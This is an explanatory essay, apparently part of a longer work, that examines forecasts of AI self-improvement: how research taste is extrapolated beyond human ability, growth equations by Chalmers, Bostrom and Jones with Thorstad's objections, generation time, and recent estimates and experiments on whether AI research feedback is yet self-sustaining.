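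The AI Futures Model, released by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in December 2025, relies on such comparisons. In episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026), Eli Lifland, who co-authored the model, explains why his team concentrates on research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. A company that could write any code instantly would still have to wait for its computers to run the experiments. He recalls that in the model even unlimited coding ability speeds up research by only about 15 times. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so a company with five times the taste gets five times as much from the same computers.

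The forecasters first ask people at AI companies how much better the best researchers are than the median researcher. They then estimate how fast AI will move through this human range, based on how fast it has done so in other fields.

In the model, the median researcher has a taste of 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3 SDs higher, has a taste of 3.7. The model assumes that each additional SD multiplies taste by the same amount, which here is the cube root of 3.7, or about 1.55. A step of 3 SDs therefore always multiplies taste by 3.7:

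| SDs above the median researcher | Calculation | Research taste |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 3.7 × 3.7 | 13.7 |
| 9 | 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7 | 50.7 |

The 99.9th percentile is closer to 3.1 SDs above the median, which lowers the last figure to about 45. If a tenfold increase in effective compute raised an AI by one SD, its taste would improve by about half, while a rise of 3 SDs would nearly quadruple it. Whether such gains would build on each other fast enough to cause an explosion also depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

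Estimates of the gap between researchers come from very small surveys. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to imagine two versions of their company, one where everybody was as good as the best employee and one where everybody was as good as the median employee. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the first company, with a factor of 3.25 coming from better choice of experiments. The forecasters had guessed 4 times as fast before seeing the answers.

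The survey answers are guesses about companies that have never existed. The best researchers may also seem better than they are because managers give them the most promising projects and the most computing power. On the other hand, AI companies choose their staff carefully, so the median employee is far more able than the average person, and the survey doesn't measure how much ability matters across that wider range.

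Kokotajlo and Lifland used the gap to define AI systems beyond the human range. Their "superintelligent AI researcher" exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median. They measure gaps as ratios, so doubling the gap means squaring the ratio. If the best researcher is worth 3.25 median ones, this AI is worth about 10.6 of the best researchers (3.25 × 3.25), or about 34 median ones.

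### Extrapolating beyond the people measured

In a discussion of the AI Futures Model, one reader said he had no idea whether someone 9 SDs above the median could find research ideas 50 times as good. Only about one person in 10¹⁹ would be that far above the median, so no such person has ever lived. Going from 3 SDs to 9 SDs therefore assumes that the pattern among human researchers continues for twice the distance anybody has observed.

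Lifland's reply cites a survey of 12 people, which he says to take "with a huge grain of salt". We can use its answers to test whether returns shrink near the top of the human range. To do this, we divide the improvement in taste per SD from the 90th percentile to the best researcher by the improvement per SD from the median to the best. The ratio is 1 if every SD multiplies taste by the same amount, and a lower ratio means returns shrink near the top. The median ratio was 1.01 if the best researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if the best of 100.

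For example, suppose the best researcher is worth 3.7 median ones. If a researcher at the 90th percentile is worth 1.7, the ratio is about 1. If that researcher is worth 2.5, most of the improvement comes by the 90th percentile, and the ratio is about 0.5. The survey answers resemble the first case, so they show no sign of diminishing returns among human researchers. Even if the 12 people are right, they are describing colleagues they have met, all of whom are within about 3 SDs of the median.

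The model also includes a limit on taste. As an AI approaches it, each further SD adds less and less, unlike in the simple calculation. Lifland says multiplying by a constant for each SD is still a good approximation around the human range. The limit makes the model more realistic, but nobody has measured where it should be.

In their earlier forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that the limit is far away, because they saw no sharp diminishing returns among the best human researchers and no reason to think that people are close to the limits of intelligence. They guessed that an AI at those limits would be at least 1,000 times as good as the best people at choosing experiments. If every 3 SDs makes a researcher 3.7 times as good, a factor of 1,000 would take another 16 SDs. The absence of diminishing returns among people is a reason to expect some gain beyond the human range, but not one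 nearly that large.

Another reader objected to treating taste as a general ability. He argued that researchers develop taste by running experiments and seeing the results. They can learn some of it from textbooks and experts, but their taste becomes less useful as the field moves into areas where past experience no longer applies. If he is right, even a very intelligent AI would need to run many experiments to acquire good taste, and keep running them to maintain it. AI could still have an advantage, since one system might learn from the experiments of every team in a company.

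The same discussion includes a criticism in the other direction, which is that the model averages the taste of everyone at a company, so a few exceptional researchers hardly change the result. The best people often set the direction for everyone else, so they may add much more than their share. The forecasters had intended to replace the simple average but did not have time.

### Ranks or standard deviations

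Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research compares two ways of extrapolating from differences between people. In both, a tenfold increase in effective compute lets a company run three times as many copies of its AI at 1.25 times the speed. The two differ only in how much the increase also improves the AI's quality.

In the rank-order version, the AI's rank in a profession improves 20-fold, so an AI as good as the 1,000th-best software engineer would become as good as the 50th-best. Greenblatt extends the scale past the best person by imagining many Earths, each with the same number of people in the profession, and asking how many you would have to search to find someone as good as the AI.

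In the SD version, the AI rises by 1.2 SDs. In a profession of two million people, someone one SD above the median ranks about 300,000th, and someone 3 SDs above ranks about 2,700th. The best person is almost 5 SDs above. Each SD improves a person's rank by a larger factor than the last, because the bell curve falls more and more steeply.

If an AI starts out as good as the 100th-best person in such a profession, the two versions soon give very different results:

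| Tenfold increases in effective compute | Rank-order version | SD version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100th best | 100th best |
| 1 | 5th best | Best of 3 Earths |
| 2 | Best of 4 Earths | Best of about 3,000 Earths |
| 3 | Best of 80 Earths | Best of about 15 million Earths |
| 6 | Best of 640,000 Earths | Best of about 10²² Earths |

Greenblatt's median guess is six tenfold increases in software progress in the first year after AI takes over all of a company's AI research. In the SD version, the AI would then be about 11 SDs above the median, or 6 above the best human. He thinks human variation probably stops at 7 to 9 SDs because of physical limits on the brain, so the last row probably describes a person who could not exist, however many Earths there were.

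Greenblatt prefers the SD version overall, though he thinks ranks may describe progress better near the level of the best people. His main reason is the game of Go. He estimates that the best Go program a company could now build would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, while the rank-order version would predict much slower progress. But Go may be an unusually favourable example, for the same reasons that AlphaGo Zero learned it so fast.

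He also suggests a method that does not need SDs. Suppose AI takes two years to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best researchers. If automated research then produces five years' worth of progress in one year, AI should cross two and a half more gaps of the same size. He estimates the gap at about 3 SDs, which gives 7.5 SDs, close to the 7.2 from the other method. This agreement only weakly supports the estimate, since both results depend on his guesses about how fast research would go.

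Neither version shows how useful a higher rank is. Greenblatt notes that the best AI researchers seem to achieve much more than the median one, so he does not expect returns to disappear as soon as AI passes the best researchers. But 6 SDs beyond the best human is farther than the best is from the median, and he thinks returns could fall sharply just beyond the human range. An AI might have more than one way to reach a goal, and then weak returns in one field would not hold it back much.

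### A chain of equal steps

Tom Davidson, who has built several models of AI progress, converts ability into numbers of researchers. In his illustration, making every researcher one SD better has the same effect as tripling their number, and either change makes research 1.5 times as fast. He assumes that each further SD has the same effect, so six SDs would make research about 11 times as fast (1.5⁶), equivalent to having 729 times as many researchers (3⁶).

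Davidson accepts that this is unrealistic, because no number of average researchers could do what a genius does. The assumption that adding researchers would keep helping without limit is also unrealistic. He hopes that these two errors roughly cancel out. They will only if each SD is as valuable as the one before, which the AI Futures Model also assumes about taste.

Small disagreements about how much one increase in effective compute speeds up research become very large after several increases. Davidson's usual assumption implies that a tenfold increase makes research 4 times as fast. When he recalculated this from the survey of eight employees and from Greenblatt's estimates, he got 2.2. After six tenfold increases, research would be about 4,100 times as fast using the first figure and about 110 times as fast using the second. The figures differ partly because they measure different things,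 since Greenblatt uses part of each increase for extra copies and speed.

Someone who questioned Davidson about his model pointed out that an AI more intelligent than anyone before it would find many ideas that are easy for it and nearly impossible for everyone else. Davidson calls this an interesting argument for expecting higher returns beyond the human range than within it. He suggests looking for the effect by comparing the best researcher in a field with the tenth-best, because the effect should grow towards the top. The survey of 12 people found no such growth, but it was too small and vague to rule it out.

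### Measuring research taste in machines

Forecasters would depend less on differences between people if they could measure the taste of AI systems directly. Anthropic has such a test, called TASTE, in which models score proposals for AI safety research. The test checks whether a model's scores favour the same proposals as the preferences recorded in the data. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the recorded preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between two proposals. Anthropic estimates that its human researchers would agree 77% of the time.

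So a model that scores 130 on an IQ test can still be worse than professional researchers at judging research ideas. Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, at 69%, though with so few pairs the true figure could be from about 58% to 80%. Anthropic found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question, and thinks future models could close the gap. Judging written proposals is only part of taste, which also includes coming up with ideas and learning from failed experiments. But if researchers repeated such a test on each new model, they could see how fast machine taste improves as effective compute grows, instead of inferring it from other fields.

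## Mathematical models of AI self-improvement

We could measure machines' research taste exactly and still not know whether self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion. Each improvement makes the researchers better, but it also uses up an idea and may leave harder problems behind. Philosophers and economists have written equations to work out which effect is stronger.

### The proportionality thesis

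Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, but he did not say how much better. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied the missing assumption in *The Singularity*. His proportionality thesis holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. On this thesis, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design a machine at least 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 steps, the latest machine would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designer.

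The thesis could fail in several ways. Human intelligence might be close to the maximum, or people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers takes a third possibility, diminishing returns, more seriously than either. A 10% gain in intelligence might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21% above the starting point, however many generations followed.

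To support the thesis, he compares Alan Turing with an average person. He thinks their abilities differed by a relatively small amount, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds this example much too weak. It comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns would stay high through dozens of rounds of improvement. It also equates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they could not have designed a computer. And if we judge design ability by results, the gap between Turing and an average person was not small.

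Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that does not need premise 1, that intelligence is a single quantity. It needs only one ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of the same ability. Other abilities would then explode too, as long as they are correlated with programming ability. Chalmers accepts that better programming might not bring a better ability to solve scientific problems or make peace.

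### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom breaks the problem into two parts:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If developers put in 100 units of effort a year and each unit of intelligence takes 20, the system gains 5 units of intelligence a year.

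Once an AI does the work itself, its optimisation power depends on its own intelligence, *I*. If the two are proportional, the result depends on what happens to recalcitrance:

| Recalcitrance as *I* rises | Rate of improvement | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to √*I* | Proportional to √*I* | Slower than exponential |
| Stays the same | Proportional to *I* | Exponential |
| Falls in proportion to 1/*I* | Proportional to *I*² | Infinite within a finite time |

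Bostrom's example with the fastest growth assumes that recalcitrance falls. He supposes that a system's capacity has been doubling every 18 months while people put in a constant effort. A system with twice the capacity then gains twice as much per month from the same effort, so each unit of gain must take half as much effort. If the system starts by contributing as much effort as the people do, and contributes more as it improves, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

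Thorstad argues that this misreads the history of computing. The 18-month doubling is based partly on Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. But the research effort needed to maintain that pace rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors is also a poor measure of intelligence. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

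Bostrom gives other reasons why recalcitrance might be low, such as training a system on a whole library or finding one crucial insight about software. Thorstad accepts that more data and better hardware will bring improvements, but sees no reason to expect the improvements to continue until machines are far more intelligent than people. He thinks there is no evidence to support the hope of a crucial insight.

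### Three exponents compared

Many models of self-improvement use a general form of Bostrom's three cases:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ

Here *A* is the system's ability, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is improving, and *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* determines how strongly current ability affects further improvement. When ability doubles, the rate of improvement is multiplied by about 1.4 if *r* is 0.5, by 2 if *r* is 1, and by 4 if *r* is 2.

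If *k* is 1 and *A* starts at 1, the solutions are:

- *r* = 0.5: *A* = (1 + *t*/2)²
- *r* = 1: *A* = eᵗ
- *r* = 2: *A* = 1/(1 − *t*)

| Time | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | Infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | – |

The difference is clearest in how long each doubling takes. When *r* is 0.5, the first three doublings take 0.83, 1.17 and 1.66 units of time, so progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the last. When *r* is 1, every doubling takes 0.69. When *r* is 2, the first three take 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time. Mathematicians call the point where the curve becomes infinite a singularity.

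A singularity eventually occurs for any *r* above 1 but for none below it. Early measurements may not be enough to tell which case applies. After one unit of time, *A* is 2.6 if *r* is 0.9 and 2.9 if *r* is 1.1, a difference that would be hard to detect with existing, rough measures of ability. After ten units, *A* is about 1,000 in the first case and infinite in the second.

People who use such models generally expect the equation to fit for a while and then fail as growth meets some limit, before anything real becomes infinite. Thorstad gives the example of a 1960 model of world population, which fitted a curve of this kind to the past and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. An explosion in AI could also stop early, and its importance would then depend on how far ability had risen.

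### How explosive growth survives diminishing returns

Thorstad's most general objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 new approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not solve this, because the difficulty is in the problems themselves.

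But growth can still be explosive if better technology also supplies more researchers. Economists often describe research with an equation from Charles Jones:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their basic productivity. The number *λ* accounts for duplicated work. If *λ* is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers increases their combined output by only 41%. The number *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

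Take *λ* as 0.5 and *β* as 0.4. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − 0.4, or 0.6, so progress is slower than exponential. Now suppose that the researchers are AI systems and that *A* is how efficiently they use computers. When efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many researchers. *L* then rises in proportion to *A*, which adds *λ* to the exponent:

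1 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.1

Growth is now explosive, although ideas are getting harder to find just as quickly as before. If *β* were 0.6, the exponent would be 0.9 and growth would not be explosive, because explosive growth requires *λ* to be larger than *β*.

Thorstad's own figures for chips illustrate this. Over 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, or about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of transistors. If the researchers themselves had run on the chips, so that research effort rose in step with the number of transistors, each doubling would have led to several more. The returns to chip research would therefore have been high enough for an explosion, even though they diminished severely.

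This does not show that an explosion would have happened, because the calculation assumes that progress requires only researchers. Making better chips also takes factories, materials and energy. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the rest cannot be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Some transistors are also only about ten atoms across, so they cannot keep shrinking. Bottlenecks and physical limits are therefore stronger objections than diminishing returns alone.

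### How the choice of scale changes the result

The exponent *r* also depends on how we measure ability. Suppose that an AI's test score rises by one point a year. Someone else prefers a scale that raises the number e, about 2.72, to the power of the score:

| Year | Score | e to the power of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 20.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 54.6 |

The score grows linearly and the exponentiated score grows exponentially, although both scales put the same machines in the same order. In the growth equation, *r* is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The claim that intelligence grows exponentially therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies a unit, and IQ cannot provide one because it only ranks people.

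*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this problem affects real measurements. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, which is based on the logarithm of the odds that one player beats another. A difference of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If a program gains 100 points a year, it is correct to say either that its rating rises linearly or that its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 78% a year.

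One of Thorstad's objections runs into this difficulty. He cites a survey of chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, in which exponential increases in computing power led to only linear gains in performance. He infers that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power, and invites his opponents to find a plausible measure that has grown exponentially. Two such measures are the odds of winning at chess and METR's time horizons, which measure AI in hours of skilled human work. It isn't obvious that either of them measures intelligence, but the same is true of Elo ratings.

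Chalmers conceded in 2010 that if his argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore allowed only scales that agree well enough with our intuitions about intelligence. Those intuitions may be enough to rank a mouse below a person, but they are little help in judging whether one machine is 10% more intelligent than another.

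A true singularity depends less on the scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm. With *r* = 2, the logarithm of *A* is only 4.6 at time 0.99 and 9.2 at time 0.9999, but it also grows without limit as time approaches 1.

However, a singularity can disappear when the same progress is measured on a scale that has a maximum. Suppose a system's error rate on a set of tasks falls steadily from 100% to zero over a year. Its average number of attempts per error is 1 divided by the error rate, which follows the same curve as *r* = 2: two after half a year, 10 after 0.9 years and infinitely many at the end. Here, infinity only means that the system has stopped making mistakes on those tasks. Time horizons could become infinite in a similar way, and the system might still lack skills that the tasks did not test.

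### Measuring efficiency

Recent models, such as the version of Jones's equation with AI researchers, measure efficiency instead of intelligence. Efficiency can be measured in a proper unit, computation. If a new method does the same work with half the computation, efficiency has doubled, and nobody needs to decide whether anything has become more intelligent.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which Forethought published in August 2026, says that this kind of model "isn't really a model of an intelligence explosion at all" and describes only an "efficiency explosion". A million copies of an ordinary researcher could do a great deal of work, but the equations do not show whether those copies would produce a machine that understands anything a person could not. The paper describes modelling growth in intelligence itself as an important remaining gap.

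One could fill the gap with human data by converting research taste into standard deviations, as the AI Futures Project does, but that reintroduces the assumption that each standard deviation is worth as much as the one before.

### The time each cycle takes

The growth equation also assumes that improvements feed back immediately. In practice, an AI can help design its successor, but the successor cannot contribute until developers have trained it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of one such cycle the "generation time".

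The delay makes a large difference. When *r* is 2 and improvement is continuous, ability becomes infinite at time 1. If each cycle instead takes a year and adds the square of the present ability, then ability starting at 1 grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five years. The growth rate rises every year, but ability is always finite. As long as the generation time stays constant and each improvement is finite, no rule for the size of the improvements can produce a singularity.

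A singularity needs infinitely many cycles in a finite time, so the cycles must keep getting shorter. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI takes two years to double the speed of computers. Because the AI then thinks twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years. The cycles also have to shrink quickly enough. If they took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time would grow without limit and there would be no singularity.

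In reality, the generation time probably has a minimum. Software that directs a model's work may take seconds to rewrite, a new training method takes months to develop, and a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades. If no doubling in Solomonoff's example could take less than three months, computers would be 16 times as fast after three years and nine months, and would then become 16 times as fast every year. Growth would accelerate at first and then become a very fast exponential.

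The paper therefore concludes that a singularity is less likely than other models suggest, but that this is not very reassuring. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never increased, a decade of progress would still happen every year.

### The strength of the feedback today

Whether AI could cause an explosion eventually is a different question from whether the feedback is strong enough now. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate its present strength. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up without any more human researchers or computers. It requires:

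return to research × effect of ability on research × effect of efficiency on ability > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. The return to research measures how much more efficient AI becomes when research effort rises. Of the other two, one measures how much research effort rises when AI models become more capable, and the other measures how much more capable the models become when methods improve.

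Like *bc* in Dickens's model of human IQ, the product determines how large each further gain is relative to the one before. If it is 0.75, a 10% gain in efficiency eventually produces a further gain of about 7.5%, then 5.6%, and so on. If it is above 1, each further gain is larger than the last. Fully automating AI research would not guarantee an explosion, because the product could still be below 1.

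Cunningham and colleagues measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculated that each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate that the actual effect since the launch of coding agents has been about 9%. A ten-point rise would have to make research four times as productive, but at the estimated rate it makes research only 2.4 times as productive. They conclude that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, but they find that the effect has been growing and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

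These figures are very uncertain. The 9% is a rough calculation based on reported gains in engineers' productivity, so it would be too high if those reports exaggerate. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain in AI methods range from 1.5 times, for the first stage of training small models, to 10 times for the whole process. If research effort tripled each year, an efficiency gain of 3 times a year would imply a return to research of 1, and a gain of 10 times would imply a return of about 2.1. Doubling the return while keeping the other terms fixed would halve the threshold to about 7%, which is below the estimated 9%. Companies also haven't published how much they spend running AI models to do research.

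Acceleration could also be narrow or brief. AI might become much better at making algorithms efficient without improving as much at other useful work, because an algorithm's speed is easy to check, unlike the quality of a business plan, for example. Or AI might improve only some of the methods used to build models. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them almost free, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI starts to improve the other process too.

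### Evidence from AI systems doing research

Experiments on AI research itself provide more direct evidence, but much of it comes from the AI companies. In one of Anthropic's tests, its models try to make a piece of AI training code run faster. Anthropic reports that the speed-up has risen from about 3 times to about 52 times.

This is a very large gain on a real part of AI research, but machines should improve fastest on this kind of task because the program can be timed after every change. The benefit to a whole project depends on how much of the work such code accounts for. If it accounts for half, a 3-fold speed-up makes the project 1.5 times as fast and a 52-fold speed-up makes it 1.96 times as fast. The 17-fold improvement in the score therefore makes the project only 31% faster than it was with the earlier model.

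Anthropic's broader finding, also self-reported, was more modest. In September 2026, it reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. METR's partly redacted report two months later gave an estimate that amounts to a doubling, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding, but the two may rest on different measures. Even a real doubling would not show that each advance was speeding up the next, because a one-off gain from better tools can double the pace of research without increasing it further.

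Kirgis and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. The researchers repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

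Two cases are too few to show how often agents would fail, and people who have already answered a question may be hard to satisfy with a different answer. But the result fits other evidence that models are much better at carrying out research than at judging what is worth doing. If that gap remains, people will have to keep making those judgments, and the number of good human researchers will limit how fast AI can improve itself.
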